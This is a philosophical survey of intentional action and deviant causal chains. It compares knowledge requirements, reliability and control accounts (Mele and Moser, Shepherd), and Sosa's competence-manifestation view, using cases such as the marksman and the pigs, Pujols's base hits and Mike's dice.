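The objection is persuasive, but it applies only to views that treat an intention as a form of knowledge or belief. Horst could hold that an intention essentially represents its effect without being a belief about it. The gardeners also don't show that a person can act intentionally without knowing what she is doing, so they don't refute the knowledge thesis. They show only that she can know what she is doing without intending it. The commitment test doesn't help the causal theorist with the pigs either. Had the marksman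 seen his bullet miss, he would presumably have fired again, so he was committed to the man's death, and his commitment caused it. Paul concludes that "deviance plagues us all" and says that no account of ordinary deviance is generally accepted.

### Ten copies

The best-known counterexample to the knowledge thesis is Davidson's carbon copier. He does not know that he is making ten copies, but if he is, he seems to be making them intentionally.

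*Action and Luminosity* (Blog of the APA, 2018) sets out a reply from Michael Thompson, a follower of Anscombe, who argues that the man gets either many tries or only one. If he gets many, he can look at the bottom sheet and, if the writing has not come through, write again on what remains of the stack. He then knows all along that he is making ten copies, much as a driver who has taken a wrong turn still knows that she is driving to a friend's house. If he gets only one try, Thompson compares him to someone who buys a lottery ticket, and Will Small compares him to a slow, untrained runner who attempts a four-minute mile. They conclude that his success would then be too lucky to be intentional, so the knowledge thesis gives the right result either way.

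Kirley agrees about the man with many tries. He thinks Thompson and Small are wrong about the man with one try, because they confuse success that is a fluke with success that surprises the agent. Suppose you name a number, roll a die and win if any other number comes up. Winning would not surprise you, but you would not win intentionally. A dancer may have such stage fright that she expects to botch a move she has performed in practice. If she gets it right, she does it intentionally, however surprised she is.

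For Kirley, what matters is whether the success comes from knowing how, and a person can know how to do something without knowing that she does. A pianist who hasn't practised for a long time might sit down to find out whether she can still play the *Moonlight Sonata*. If she gets through it, she has played it intentionally, using a skill she was not sure she still had. The copier with a single try may be in the same position. If he is, his skill explains his success, and the knowledge he lacks would not have explained it even if he had it.

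Davidson does not say how often his carbon copier succeeds, and the verdict seems to depend on it. His success looks like a lottery win if he makes ten copies once in a thousand attempts, but not if he does so most of the time.

### A base hit

Shepherd and Carter improve on the copier example by choosing an agent whose skill nobody doubts, the greatest hitter in baseball, whom they call Pujols. He intends to hit a home run, believes as he swings that he is hitting one, controls every part of the swing superbly, and hits it. They hold that he hits the home run intentionally but does not know, at any point, that he is hitting one.

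Shepherd and Carter switch from home runs to base hits because even the best sluggers hit home runs in fewer than one in ten of their official turns at bat, so someone might reply that hitting a home run is also a sort of lottery. For a base hit, the batter only has to hit the ball where the fielders cannot stop him from reaching first base. The real Albert Pujols had 212 hits in 2003 and batted .359, when the average player batted .263. It would be odd to say that none of those hits was intentional. But he failed nearly two times in three, and beliefs formed in a way that goes wrong that often are not knowledge. Shepherd and Carter rely mainly on this contrast to support their claim that intentional action tolerates more nearby failure than knowledge does.

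A defender of the knowledge thesis might deny that knowledge requires safe belief. Shepherd and Carter answer that Pujols's belief doesn't count as knowledge on rival accounts either. Sosa holds that knowledge must come from a reliable competence to believe truly, and Shepherd and Carter put the necessary reliability closer to nine in ten than to Pujols's batting average. Other accounts require a knower to be able to rule out the relevant ways of being wrong, and a batter in mid-swing can't rule out that a fielder will catch the ball.

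Small's account of practical knowledge doesn't fit the case either. He holds that an agent who knows what she is doing knows that if she succeeds it will be no accident, and if she fails it will be. This is plausible for filling a cistern, but a batter can make no mistake and still be out.

Kirley is less sure about the sporting examples. A batter faces an opponent who is trying to outwit him, and he usually can't know in advance what he ought to do, so his choice of means is partly a guess. That may make even a good hit less than fully intentional. Shepherd and Carter also give examples without an opponent. In one, Rick shaves over a rough patch of skin in the same careful way each time and only sometimes avoids drawing blood. Kirley's worry doesn't apply to this case, but it is less obvious that Rick intentionally avoids cutting himself than that Pujols intentionally hits the ball.

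Piñeros Glasscock has argued against the knowledge thesis without relying on verdicts about risky successes. In his example, Sisyphus washes a floor with water that gets gradually dirtier. At first he is cleaning the floor, but by the end he is only moving dirt around. Just before the cleaning stops, he may still be cleaning intentionally, but his belief that he is cleaning would be false a moment later. If knowledge must be safe, he doesn't know at that point that he is cleaning.

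The Blog of the APA's *Comment on Action and Luminosity* (2018) suggests the possible reply that if believing something makes it true, nearby cases of error may not threaten knowledge of it. This would suit practical knowledge as Anscombe describes it, but Sisyphus cannot make dirty water clean the floor by believing that it does. Beddor and Pavese, in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, instead reformulate the requirement so that agents need not always be in a position to know that they are acting intentionally. According to Shepherd and Carter, the baseball case still counts against the reformulated version, because Pujols's control, unlike Sisyphus's, does not fade and is the same whether he gets a hit or fails.

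### Weaker requirements

A weaker requirement is that someone who acts intentionally must know what she is doing under some description. Davidson and Setiya both accept versions of it. Pujols knows that he is swinging a bat, and the copier knows that he is writing. Shepherd and Carter consider the weaker requirement a significant concession but do not try to refute it. It may hold for action in general, and it would explain what is wrong in the climber's case, since he does nothing intentionally when he loosens his hold. But it does not explain what is wrong in the marksman's case, because he knows that he is shooting at the man.

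Setiya also allows for partial belief, so that, roughly, an agent need not believe outright that she is doing something as long as she is more confident of it than she would otherwise be. The copier can meet this condition despite his doubts. Pavese has a more demanding requirement, that the agent know she is sufficiently likely to succeed. Shepherd and Carter challenge it with the example of Ticha, a basketball player who underrates herself. She takes a shot that has an even chance of going in, believes the chance is about one in four, and scores. They think she scores intentionally, although her belief about her chances is false.

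This example is consistent with Setiya's condition, since Ticha is more confident that she is scoring than she would be if she had held on to the ball. The marksman also meets the condition, since he is more confident that he is killing the man than he would be if he had not fired. He meets Pavese's condition as well, because he knows that he is likely to be killing the man.

Requiring knowledge of what one is doing therefore has the same problem as requiring knowledge of the means. A version strict enough to exclude the marksman's killing also seems to exclude Pujols's hit, and weaker versions exclude neither. Anyone who thinks that Pujols gets his hit intentionally must look for the difference between the two cases in how each success came about.

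Carter and Andrada (2024), in *Intentional action, knowledge, and cognitive extension*, question a different assumption, that an agent's knowledge has to be in her head. They argue that this assumption makes knowledge requirements too restrictive, and that requiring only belief does not remove the problem. For instance, someone who relies on a notebook for the steps of a task may not remember them. Counting the notebook's contents as part of what she knows would make the requirement easier to meet, but it would not help a batter whose difficulty is that the ball may go to a fielder.

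John Schwenkler, a commentator on Anscombe, accepts that her claim is false as a universal rule. He still holds that people who act intentionally typically know what they are doing, and that exceptions need a special explanation. Shepherd and Carter dispute that the exceptions are unusual, but they compare the general idea to the claim that cats have tails, which is true even though some cats have none. On this reading, the marksman's ignorance would not show that he killed unintentionally, because his case could be an exception.

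## Requiring a reliable route under the agent's control

Pujols gets his hit with a swing that he controls and that often produces hits. The marksman's bullet misses, and a frightened herd kills his victim. Some philosophers think this difference explains why only Pujols succeeds intentionally. On their view, an agent need not know how she will succeed, or that she is succeeding, as long as she succeeds by a reliable route under her control.

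### Following a plan

Alfred Mele and Paul Moser developed a detailed version of this view in "Intentional Action" (1994), and Shepherd still considers it the most detailed analysis available. They hold that a person does something intentionally if and only if she meets four conditions:

1. She does it, and her doing it is an action.
2. In doing it, she follows a plan that is part of her intention.
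3. Either the way she does it is close to the way her evidence indicated, or doing it manifests a reliable skill of hers at doing it that way.
4. Her route is a predictively reliable means to success, and this reliability depends on her having reliable control over whether she succeeds.

A route is predictively reliable if someone who knew only the agent's accurate evidence and her relevant skills could reasonably predict that she would succeed by it. The agent doesn't have to make the prediction. Because skills count, the definition also covers people who misunderstand their own abilities, such as the ball players whose evidence wrongly suggests that they watch the ball all the way into their hands, but who catch it by a reliable skill.

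Mele and Moser use the example of Ann to show why evidence matters. Ann supervises admissions at an orchestra hall, where men get blue slips and women get red ones. She keeps the blue slips in her left pocket and the red ones in her right, and she wears gloves and hands the slips out without looking. One evening she reaches into her left pocket for Harry's slip and takes out a white piece of litmus paper that nobody knows is there. The paper turns blue as soon as a human hand touches it, so when Harry takes it, he gets a blue slip, as Ann intended.

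Ann did everything she set out to do. She took a slip from her left pocket and gave it to Harry, and he ended up with a blue one. Armstrong's test, which compares events with the agent's practical reasoning, would exclude this success only if her reasoning included the slip's being blue all along. Mele and Moser find the coincidence in the mismatch between what happened and her evidence, which indicated that the slip was blue when she took it out, although it turned blue only in Harry's hand. Her skill at handing out slips doesn't explain the success, since it had nothing to do with the change of colour.

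This condition requires less than knowledge. Kirley's man in the country full of toy guns has evidence that he is holding a real gun, and he is. If he shoots at a target and hits it in the normal way, he meets the condition whether or not he knows that the gun is real.

Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, objects to the condition about following a plan. On that condition, the gunman did not kill intentionally because he planned to kill with a bullet in the chest, and that didn't happen. Di Nucci replies that the gunman intended simply to shoot his victim dead, so adding this detail changes his intention and doesn't explain the original case. The more detailed plan also leaves room for new deviant cases. Suppose a bulletproof vest stops the bullet at the victim's chest, but the impact knocks her onto a knife that kills her. We could add that the bullet itself must kill her,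 but someone could then find a deviant way for that to happen. Eventually the plan would contain more detail than people have in mind when they act.

Even a perfect match with the plan would not be enough. In another of Di Nucci's examples, Ian shoots at Jen and the bullet goes exactly where he planned, but only because an invisible superhero takes hold of it halfway and guides it there. Di Nucci concludes that Ian did not control the shot. He thinks the pigs case also lacks control, because nobody can control a herd of wild pigs.

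The superhero case shows that an agent can follow a plan and succeed without succeeding intentionally. Mele and Moser can accept this because they have other conditions, and Ian fails the one about evidence and skill. His evidence gave no hint of a superhero, and his skill with a gun does not explain where the bullet went.

Di Nucci's own account of control has a problem with ordinary shootings. He borrows the idea of guidance from Harry Frankfurt, who gives the example of a driver coasting downhill. The driver guides the car, even if he never touches the controls, because he is ready and able to intervene. A gunman can't intervene once the bullet has left the gun. If control required that ability, nobody would ever kill intentionally by shooting, so the gunman's inability to steer the pigs cannot be what sets that case apart from ordinary shootings.

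### Control as a rate of success

Shepherd explains control in terms of what an agent can repeat. If someone's success looks like luck, we wonder whether she could do it again. He measures an agent's degree of control over a goal by how often she achieves it across a well-chosen set of circumstances. In each of them, a plan with that goal helps to cause what she does. Suppose Bill throws a dart at the bullseye in 100 such circumstances and hits it 11 times. His degree of control over hitting it is 0.11. If his dart lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times, he has more control over coming close than over hitting it.

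By this measure, an agent can have control without being confident of success. Quillien's *Luck and intentional action* describes a study in which Mele and Cushman told people about Earl, an excellent bowler who believes that the pins are made of stone. He thinks he has almost no chance of knocking them down, but they are ordinary wooden pins and he does it easily. Most participants said he knocked them down intentionally. Their answer suggests that people care about the agent's actual chances, at least when the agent has the relevant skill, and it is a problem for the view that intentional success requires believing that one is likely to succeed.

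An agent who has control over a goal can still reach it by accident, so Shepherd also has to explain what exercising control is. In his view, an agent exercises control when her result is within her normal range and comes about by a causal pathway that leads to such results often enough in similar circumstances. This is his account of causation "in the right way", which Davidson despaired of spelling out.

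To decide which circumstances are similar, Shepherd starts with the actual ones, holds the relevant features fixed and lets the others vary. For example, Tormund is anxious but well rested. He usually does badly if we hold only his anxiety fixed, and well if we hold only his rest fixed. Shepherd would hold both fixed, because both are true of Tormund when he acts.

This account doesn't identify any particular mechanism as the normal one. The philosopher Wayne Wu has proposed that human agents exercise control when their intentions direct their attention appropriately. Shepherd objects that intentions could also affect attention in deviant ways, so "appropriately" needs the same explanation as "in the right way". He also doubts that one link between intention and attention could cover every kind of agent and action. A success rate applies more widely, but it depends on which circumstances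 we choose.

### The pigs, condition by condition

Shepherd uses this account of control in his analysis of intentional action, which has five conditions. He counts anything an agent causes as part of her behaviour, so the marksman's behaviour includes the death as well as the shot.

| Condition | The marksman and the pigs |
|---|---|
| Cause: the agent's plan causes her behaviour | Met. He fires because he plans to shoot the man. |
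| Match: her behaviour comes close enough to a relevant aspect of the plan | Met for the goal, since the man dies, though the bullet misses. |
| Control: it comes close because she exercised control over it | Not met. He controls the firing, but the death comes about by a stampede. |
| Type: her behaviour comes close enough to the type of action in question | Met, if causing the death in this way is enough for killing. |
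| Good plan: following the plan with enough control is a reliable way to do that type of thing | Met. Trained marksmen who carry out such plans usually kill. |

The marksman therefore fails the control condition. He aimed and fired with great control, but a shot that misses and frightens pigs rarely kills its intended victim. Davidson's original gunman, whom Keil calls unpractised, probably fails the good-plan condition as well. Whether the type condition is met is also open to doubt, since Di Nucci thinks the pigs killed the victim. The marksman's good plan corresponds to his knowledge that shooting was a way to kill the man, and neither is enough to make the killing intentional. The control condition adds what the knowledge requirement lacked, because it concerns how this death came about.

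Shepherd's control condition gives the right verdict only if we let the herd's position, its nervousness and the direction it will run vary. If we hold these fixed, shots like this one will kill the man nearly every time, and the marksman seems to meet the condition. If we hold the gust fixed too, his plan to kill the man with a bullet stops being a good one. Shepherd could reasonably answer that these details should vary because herds move unpredictably. But he needs a reason for choosing them that does not assume the killing was deviant. He accepts that success through a dependable detour can be intentional, and his conditions also seem to imply that Susie annoys Joe intentionally, since her tapping works every evening.

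The same choice arises for Ann. Shepherd has no separate condition about evidence, because he thinks bad evidence matters only because it produces bad plans, which fail more often. That is usually true, but Ann's plan could hardly have failed that evening, since the paper in her pocket would have turned blue in any bare hand. To agree with Mele and Moser that her success was a coincidence, he would have to let the contents of her pocket vary, so that it might have held ordinary white paper instead.

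Rare successes raise another problem. Shepherd imagines an agent who succeeds only 4 per cent of the time. If her successes and failures result from different pathways, we can examine them separately. If they result from the same pathway, he says that both are non-deviant and that her successes involve some luck. This would allow Pujols's hits to count as intentional. But Shepherd also requires that the pathway lead to success with "sufficient frequency", and 4 per cent seems sufficient only if the standard is very low. With a standard that low, a man whose stray shots sent pigs trampling over his enemies one time in 25 would also exercise control over their deaths. Shepherd could set different standards for different tasks, but he would then have to explain why killing people by accidental stampede does not count as a hard task with a low standard.

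### Mike's dice

Mele and Moser credit Michael Costa with a case in which an agent is very likely to succeed but seems to have no control. Mike, who has no special talent for dice, will win $20 on his next roll of two fair dice if he rolls anything except a double six. He plans to do that and win the money, though he realises that he might be unlucky. He rolls a seven. Two dice can land in 36 equally likely ways, and only one of them is a double six, so his chance of success was 35 in 36, or about 97 per cent. (Shepherd gives about 92 per cent, but his argument does not depend on the exact figure.)

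According to Mele and Moser, Mike did not intentionally roll something other than a double six, because he had no control over which sides landed face up. They also deny that he has a skill, since they define skill as a tendency to succeed more often than chance alone would allow. They call cases like this statistically reliable luck and designed their last condition to exclude them. That condition requires the route to be reliable because of the agent's control, whereas Mike's is reliable because of the dice.

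Shepherd asks what reliable control could be if it is not just a strong tendency to succeed. It can't be the power to determine every aspect of what one does, since nobody has that. Some philosophers suggest it is the power to raise one's chances of success. Shepherd uses an argument from Joshua Gert against them. A killer might trigger a device with a 92 per cent chance of killing his victim. He can do nothing to improve those odds, but if the victim dies, the killer has obviously killed him intentionally.

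Shepherd also compares Mike with Nash, a basketball player who makes 92 per cent of his free throws. Nash admits that some of his misses are his fault, because he could have taken a deep breath or concentrated harder. But sometimes he misses after doing everything he can, and once he has done that, his chances are as fixed as Mike's. Shepherd concludes that "reliability is the most we can require", and so Mike succeeds intentionally. Shepherd admits that this is unintuitive. He thinks the dice mislead us because their odds are rigid, their workings are hidden and Mike can't intervene once he has thrown them. In his view, most intentional actions include parts like this.

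This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that control requires being able to intervene right up to the outcome. But it compares Mike with Nash only after Nash has released the ball. Before that, Nash has a great deal of influence and could miss if he wanted to. If Mike wanted a double six, he would throw the dice the same way, with a 97 per cent chance of getting something else.

John Bishop's account of control makes this difference central. Bishop holds that an agent exercises control only if her behaviour would have changed to match her intention over a wide enough range of different intentions. Shepherd rejects this because an agent might be able to carry out one plan very well but none of its variations, and he seems right. Someone who can wiggle his ears in only one way can still wiggle them intentionally. But he can also keep them still, so he can choose between the outcome he wants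 and its opposite.

Gert's killer also has such a choice. He can't improve the odds once he triggers the device, but he can let his victim live by leaving it alone. Mike can refuse to throw, but this won't get him a double six. So Gert's case shows that a person can act intentionally without being able to improve her odds, but not that she needs no influence over which outcome occurs.

Suppose the igniter on a gas ring fails at random, once in 36 presses on average, and nobody can do anything about it. A cook who presses it and gets a flame has surely lit the ring intentionally. Her chance of success was the same as Mike's, so reliability can't distinguish the two cases. The difference is that she could choose whether to have the ring lit or unlit, while Mike had no such choice between a seven and a double six.

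The cook is a better example than the killer because people judge killings differently from trivial successes. In a puzzle Butler published in 1978, Brown tries to roll a six in one story, and in the other he tries to kill Smith with a revolver that has one live round in its six chambers. The odds are the same, but *The Butler problem revisited* reports that 92.5 per cent of the students who read about the killing called it intentional, while 90 per cent of those who read about the die said that Brown did not intentionally roll the six. Good outcomes can have a similar effect. Quillien cites an experiment in which people judged that someone had intentionally prevented a nuclear explosion by guessing a ten-digit password, as Fred does in Pavese's example. People may therefore say that Gert's killer acts intentionally more because of the death than because of his 92 per cent.

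Experiments with small stakes give some support to both sides. Quillien describes work by Ericson and colleagues on people who want a pink gumball from a machine that dispenses one at random. Participants were more likely to say that a person got a pink gumball intentionally when the machine held a larger share of them. This favours Shepherd, since the odds affected judgments even though no skill was involved. But participants were also more likely to say so if the person could have used a second machine that held mostly grey gumballs. That option didn't change her odds of getting a pink one from the machine she used, though it meant that she would probably have got a grey one if she had wanted it.

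Pavese and Henne asked participants in another experiment about a game-show contestant who presses a button that he thinks will open one of ten doors at random. If door three opens, he wins a car. Unknown to him, someone has rigged the button so that it always opens door three. Participants denied that he opened that door intentionally, although on Shepherd's account pressing the button seems to be a perfectly reliable way to carry out his plan. Shepherd could reply that the participants were imagining the normal game, in which the button works at random, and Quillien tentatively suggests much the same explanation. But the participants' verdict would also make sense if intentional success requires some influence over the outcome, because the contestant could not have opened any other door.

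These experiments are evidence about the ordinary concept of intentional action. They don't refute Shepherd, because he says he is willing to depart from ordinary usage where a more precise concept would be more useful. He would still have to show that counting Mike's roll as intentional is useful. Since his account could require some influence over the outcome without mentioning knowledge, the dice case is not a reason to return to the knowledge views.

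### Reliability and safety

Requiring that a success be safe as well as reliable might exclude Mike. A good marksman who hits a target just before it drops out of sight is reliable, but his hit is not safe. A success can also be safe without being reliable. Suppose Otto is always late for the 8:10 train and usually misses it. One day a signal fault holds the train at the platform for half an hour, and he boards with plenty of time. He could not easily have missed the train that day, so his success is safe, but he does not reliably catch it.

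Otto catches the train intentionally, and the good shot hits his target intentionally. Intentional success therefore requires neither a high rate of success over the agent's ordinary attempts nor safety. Shepherd's account can allow for Otto, because it starts from the actual circumstances, which include the delay. Reliability measured this way is much closer to safety. It still differs from strict safety, which requires success in all similar situations. A weaker kind of safety requires success only in most or sufficiently many.

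Neither strict safety nor a weaker version of it separates Mike from the athletes. If he had moved his wrist slightly differently, he might have rolled a double six, so his success is not strictly safe, but neither are Nash's free throws or Pujols's hits. A weaker standard that allows for Nash's misses will also allow for a double six, which is less likely than a miss. And any standard low enough to include Pujols, who fails nearly two times in three, will include Mike, who fails one time in 36.

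Changing the required rate of success, whether in similar situations or over a wider range, will not help anyone who thinks that Pujols gets his hit intentionally but that Mike does not intentionally avoid a double six. They need a different kind of condition, perhaps influence over which outcome occurs, or Sosa's requirement that the success manifest the agent's competence.

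## Requiring that success manifest competence

Pujols fails far more often than Mike, yet many people would say that only Pujols succeeds intentionally. One difference is that a base hit shows the batter's timing, strength and years of practice, whereas a seven shows nothing about the person who threw the dice. Ernest Sosa built a theory of knowledge and intentional action on this idea. He holds that an agent succeeds intentionally when her success manifests her competence, much as a fragile glass manifests its fragility by breaking.

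### Accurate, adroit and apt

Sosa's main example is archery. A shot is accurate if it hits the target and adroit if it shows the archer's skill. A beginner's lucky hit is accurate but not adroit, while an expert's skillful shot is adroit even if the wind makes it miss. Suppose an expert shoots well, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back into the bullseye. This shot is both accurate and adroit, but the archer's skill is not why it hit the target. Sosa calls a shot apt only if it is accurate because it is adroit, so this one is not apt.

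None of these words implies approval. Turri points out in *Knowledge as Achievement, More or Less* that an assassin succeeds if he fatally wounds his victim, however much we deplore the result.

Sosa treats a belief as an attempt to get at the truth. A belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if it comes from an intellectual competence such as good eyesight or careful reasoning, and apt if it is true because it is competent. He identifies knowledge with apt belief. Gettier's Smith reasoned well and his belief is true, but the coins in his own pocket make it true, not his good reasoning. (Christian Piller attacks the comparison with the archer.)

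"Mind-World Relations" (Sosa 2015) extends this account to action and perception. According to Hazlett's commentary, *The Normativity of Mind-World Relations* (2015), Sosa takes action to be apt intention, so a person acts when her doing something manifests her competence to do it. Perception is apt perceptual experience, in which a person's visual system succeeds at what it evolved to do. In *On Metaphysical Analysis*, Sosa (2015) presents this as a single solution to three problems: Davidson's about action, Gettier's about knowledge, and Paul Grice's about perception, which is that an object can cause an experience of itself without the person seeing it.

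The marksman's attempt to kill his victim is adroit, since he aims and fires well, and accurate, since the victim dies. But the death is not due to his marksmanship, so the attempt is not apt. The attempt by Davidson's original gunman is not even adroit, because he showed no skill.

Sosa also discusses a waiter who wants to startle his boss by knocking over a stack of dishes. The intention makes him so nervous that he staggers into the stack, and the crash startles the boss. Presumably the waiter is able to knock over dishes on purpose, but he did not use that ability here. The same requirement therefore excludes both the waiter's basic deviance and the marksman's consequential deviance. This is an advantage over requiring knowledge of the means, because the waiter knows how to knock over a stack of dishes.

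### Skill, shape and situation

A competence is a disposition to succeed reliably when one tries in suitable circumstances. Sosa divides a complete competence into skill, shape and situation. A good driver who has fallen asleep keeps his driving skill but is in no shape to drive. When he is awake and sober but on a sheet of ice, only his situation is bad. He is completely competent to drive safely only when all three are right. In *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action* (2015), Sosa applies the same division to answering a question. A person needs a basic ability to answer questions of that kind, must be alert and sober, and must be in a suitable situation, for example with enough light and close enough to see.

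The marksman had the skill and was alert and sober. His situation was also good, unless it includes a gust that came after he fired. If it does, he was not completely competent to shoot the man at that moment. If it does not, he was completely competent, but the death did not manifest his competence. Either way, Sosa can deny that the killing was apt.

A person may also be in a good situation by luck. Turri adapts an example from Duncan Pritchard in which an archer, Fielding, picks one of hundreds of targets and hits the bullseye with a skilful shot in still air. Hidden force fields protect all the other targets and would have repelled his arrow. Fielding could easily have missed, so his hit is unsafe, but it still manifests his skill. The competence requirement seems to give the right verdict on intentional success too, since he surely hit the target intentionally. He resembles Kirley's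 man who shoots straight with one of the few real guns in a country full of toy guns.

Pritchard uses the example against Sosa's account of knowledge. Suppose that Henry sees a barn from the road and believes that it is a barn, but the locals have replaced nearly every other barn in the county with a fake that would have fooled him. Henry's true belief manifests his eyesight just as Fielding's hit manifests his archery, but Pritchard thinks that Henry does not know that it is a barn. If Pritchard is right, aptness isn't enough for knowledge.

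Turri thinks that Henry does know, but he also describes a fallback on which knowledge requires that the safety of a belief, and not just its truth, manifest the believer's competence. Even if that is right, intentional action has no matching requirement, because Fielding succeeds intentionally although his competence doesn't explain why he chose the one unprotected target. People who share Pritchard's intuition about the barn should therefore conclude that knowledge is compatible with less luck than intentional success is.

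In *Judgment and Agency* (2015), Sosa calls a higher kind of success "full aptness". It requires the agent also to judge competently whether her attempt is likely enough to succeed aptly, and to be guided by that judgment. Ticha, the basketball player who underrates her chances, could make an apt shot but not a fully apt one. This distinction can preserve some of the appeal of the knowledge views, since it allows that an agent who misjudges her chances lacks something, even though she may still succeed intentionally.

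### From "because" to "manifest"

In 2007, Sosa held that a performance is apt only if its success, as well as the performance itself, is due to the agent's skill. The two gusts seem to cause trouble for this account, because the archer's skill is part of the reason his arrow is in the bullseye. If he had shot badly, the second gust would probably have blown his arrow somewhere else. Sosa can answer that what explains why a thing exists need not explain what is true of it. Turri's *Manifest Failure* illustrates this with a carpenter whose skill explains why a house exists but not why its owners abandoned it. Similarly, the archer's skill explains why there was a good shot, while the gusts explain why it hit.

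Ward (2023), in *Extending Credit*, describes a case in which this answer fails. An angel sees the wind blow a fine shot off course and, because she pities the waste of so much skill, steers the arrow back to the bullseye. The archer's skill explains the hit as well as the shot, because it is why the angel helped, but the archer still doesn't hit the bullseye skilfully.

Turri gives a similar case about belief. Sherlock Holmes has worked out that a Dr Hubble committed a murder. Watson is examining the scene, and Holmes sees that Watson's competent but less than masterly methods will lead him to conclude, wrongly, that the murderer has a limp. Holmes admires how well Watson is working and doesn't want to discourage him, so he kicks Hubble hard enough to lame him. When Watson announces that the criminal has a limp, his belief is true because he investigated competently, but he does not know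 it.

One could change the story of the pigs in the same way. Suppose a swineherd who admires good shooting sees the marksman's bullet blow wide, and drives his pigs over the victim so that the shot isn't wasted. The marksman's skill now explains the death, by way of the swineherd's admiration, but the marksman still doesn't kill the man intentionally. So deviant causal chains are also a problem for the requirement that a success be due to skill. Sosa replaced it with the requirement that the success manifest the agent's competence. Turri makes the same change but calls such performances "adept", and keeps "apt" for successes that merely happen because of competence.

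### Does manifestation explain the right way?

People readily distinguish an outcome that manifests a disposition from one that the disposition merely helps cause, even in lifeless things. Turri imagines a baby who knocks over a glass, which falls and breaks. At another meal, a guest knocks a glass carafe off the table, and someone catches it because it is fragile. Fragility helps explain both why the glass broke and why the carafe did not, but only the breaking manifests fragility.

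The carafe case differs from the pigs case because fragile things don't tend to stay whole, whereas the marksman gets exactly the kind of result his skill tends to produce. In a closer example from Hazlett, a fragile glass falls to the floor, and just as it lands, a zapper who hates fragile things shatters it. The glass breaks because it is fragile, but its breaking does not manifest its fragility. Turri gives a case without a second agent who might seem to take the credit. A badly insulated wire in a microwave oven overheats and catches fire, and the fire spreads and boils the water inside. The oven boils the water, but not by manifesting its power to boil water.

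*Dispositions, manifestations, and causal structure* illustrates the general point with salt. Salt manifests its disposition to dissolve only if it goes through a distinctive kind of causal process, so starting with solid salt and ending with a solution isn't enough.

These examples show that deviance is not specific to minds. Ward uses this against the knowledge views, since a microwave can heat water in a deviant way but knows nothing. The argument works against anyone who claims that all deviance comes from ignorance. It works less well against someone who thinks that intentional action has its own requirements, which microwaves could not be expected to meet.

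The obvious objection to Sosa is that "manifests" is just a new name for "causes in the right way". Hazlett explains that the older phrase leaves people unsatisfied because "the right way" to cause an action may mean no more than the way that results in an action. If we must decide whether the marksman killed intentionally before we can tell whether the death manifests his competence, we can't use manifestation to explain why he didn't kill intentionally.

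Sosa answers that we already understand manifestation and need no further analysis of it. He compares it to politeness. A community distinguishes polite from impolite behaviour by conventions that perhaps nobody can state, and in the same way it distinguishes success that manifests competence from success that competence merely causes. People have good reason to make this distinction, since they use it to decide whom to praise, blame and trust.

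A more modest answer is that the account makes progress even if it leaves manifestation unexplained. It replaces three puzzles, about action, perception and knowledge, with one puzzle about dispositions in general. Turri recommends leaving that puzzle to metaphysicians, and Ward reports that Sosa agrees.

The modest answer seems right but incomplete. We need no view about intentions to judge that the zapped glass did not manifest its fragility, so the account is not simply circular. But we do need to know roughly how fragile things break. To judge the marksman, we must likewise know how marksmanship leads to a death, in enough detail to exclude a death caused by stampeding pigs but not one caused by an unexpected ricochet, and Armstrong's test had the same difficulty.

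The bold answer needs a convention that gives the right results, and the one in Hazlett's summary does not. On that summary, a glass manifests its fragility when it shatters in normal conditions because it is disposed to shatter in them. But as Turri points out, Watson investigates in conditions that are normal for an investigation. The way his conclusion comes to be true is abnormal. If the convention also covers the route to the success, we must again ask which routes are normal. Perhaps people settle this by convention without being able to say how. In that case Sosa has said something about where the distinction comes from, but not what about the pigs puts the killing on one side of it.

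### Weak abilities and easy successes

Manifestation originally seemed useful because it might separate Pujols from Mike. Whether it does depends on what a competence is. In 2007, Sosa described a competence as a disposition that, in suitably normal conditions, would "ensure (or make highly likely)" success. Pujols has no such disposition to get base hits.

Turri concludes that a success can manifest an unreliable ability. He considers Ted Williams the best hitter in baseball history, yet in his best season Williams got hits only about four times in ten. When eleven-month-old Geno takes his first two steps, they manifest his growing ability to walk, even though he would usually fall over. Similarly, an unreliable flashlight manifests its power when it lights a room. Dixon (2020) notes that Turri differs here from Sosa and from John Greco, another defender of this kind of view, who both require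 a reliable competence.

Turri's version seems better for intentional action, since Geno's steps and Pujols's hit both look intentional. Sosa could try to keep the reliability requirement by describing the competence differently, perhaps as a disposition to swing in the way most likely to produce a hit. But then the success that manifests the competence would be the swing, and we would still have to explain how the hit can be intentional.

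Ward reports a dilemma from Ian Church. If a success must manifest a great deal of ability, ordinary knowledge becomes too rare, but if a little is enough, Gettier cases count as knowledge. Ward replies that the dilemma confuses how much ability a person has with how fully she manifests it. Hawks see better than humans, but both see when they fully manifest the eyesight they have. Geno has only a slight ability to walk, but he fully manifests it. The marksman has great ability, but his victim's death does not manifest it.

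This also helps with an objection from Hetherington (2012), who argues that requiring manifestation amounts to requiring infallibility, although Gettier's puzzle concerns fallible knowledge. A success that manifests an ability cannot be a failure, but that is true of any success. The ability itself can still be fallible, and Geno's is as fallible as an ability could be.

Mike is a problem for any definition of competence based only on reliability. He would nearly always avoid rolling a double six, so he seems to have a reliable disposition to succeed, and his roll of seven seems to manifest it.

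Ward argues in another chapter that an activity's virtues are more than reliable dispositions, and proposes that they are traits that overcome the activity's characteristic difficulties. Pujols has such traits, since it is hard to hit a ball that an opponent is trying to throw past you. Mike doesn't need such traits, because it is not difficult to roll something other than a double six.

But many things people do intentionally are not difficult either. The cook with the imperfect igniter overcomes no difficulty when she lights the gas, yet she lights it intentionally. That chapter of Ward's is about when people deserve credit for a success, and perhaps we give credit only where there is something to overcome. Credit also does not require the agent to have aimed at exactly what she did. Ward holds that a pitcher deserves credit for throwing a ball at a hundred miles an hour if he manifests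 his arm strength, and would not require him to know his speed. Shepherd's sprinter Dan would deserve credit on the same grounds for running his race in under ten seconds, whether or not he did so intentionally.

So the requirement that success manifest competence distinguishes Mike from the cook only if we say more about competence. We could naturally add that competence includes influence over which outcome occurs, which the cook has and Mike lacks. That influence would then be part of competence rather than an alternative to it.

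### The most salient cause

Greco offers an account of what it means to succeed because of one's ability. Any success has many causes, and when we say it happened because of one of them, we pick out the salient cause, the one that stands out given what is normal and what interests us. He proposes that a person knows something when her ability is the salient cause of her true belief. Applied to action, this would mean that she succeeds intentionally when her skill is the salient cause of her success.

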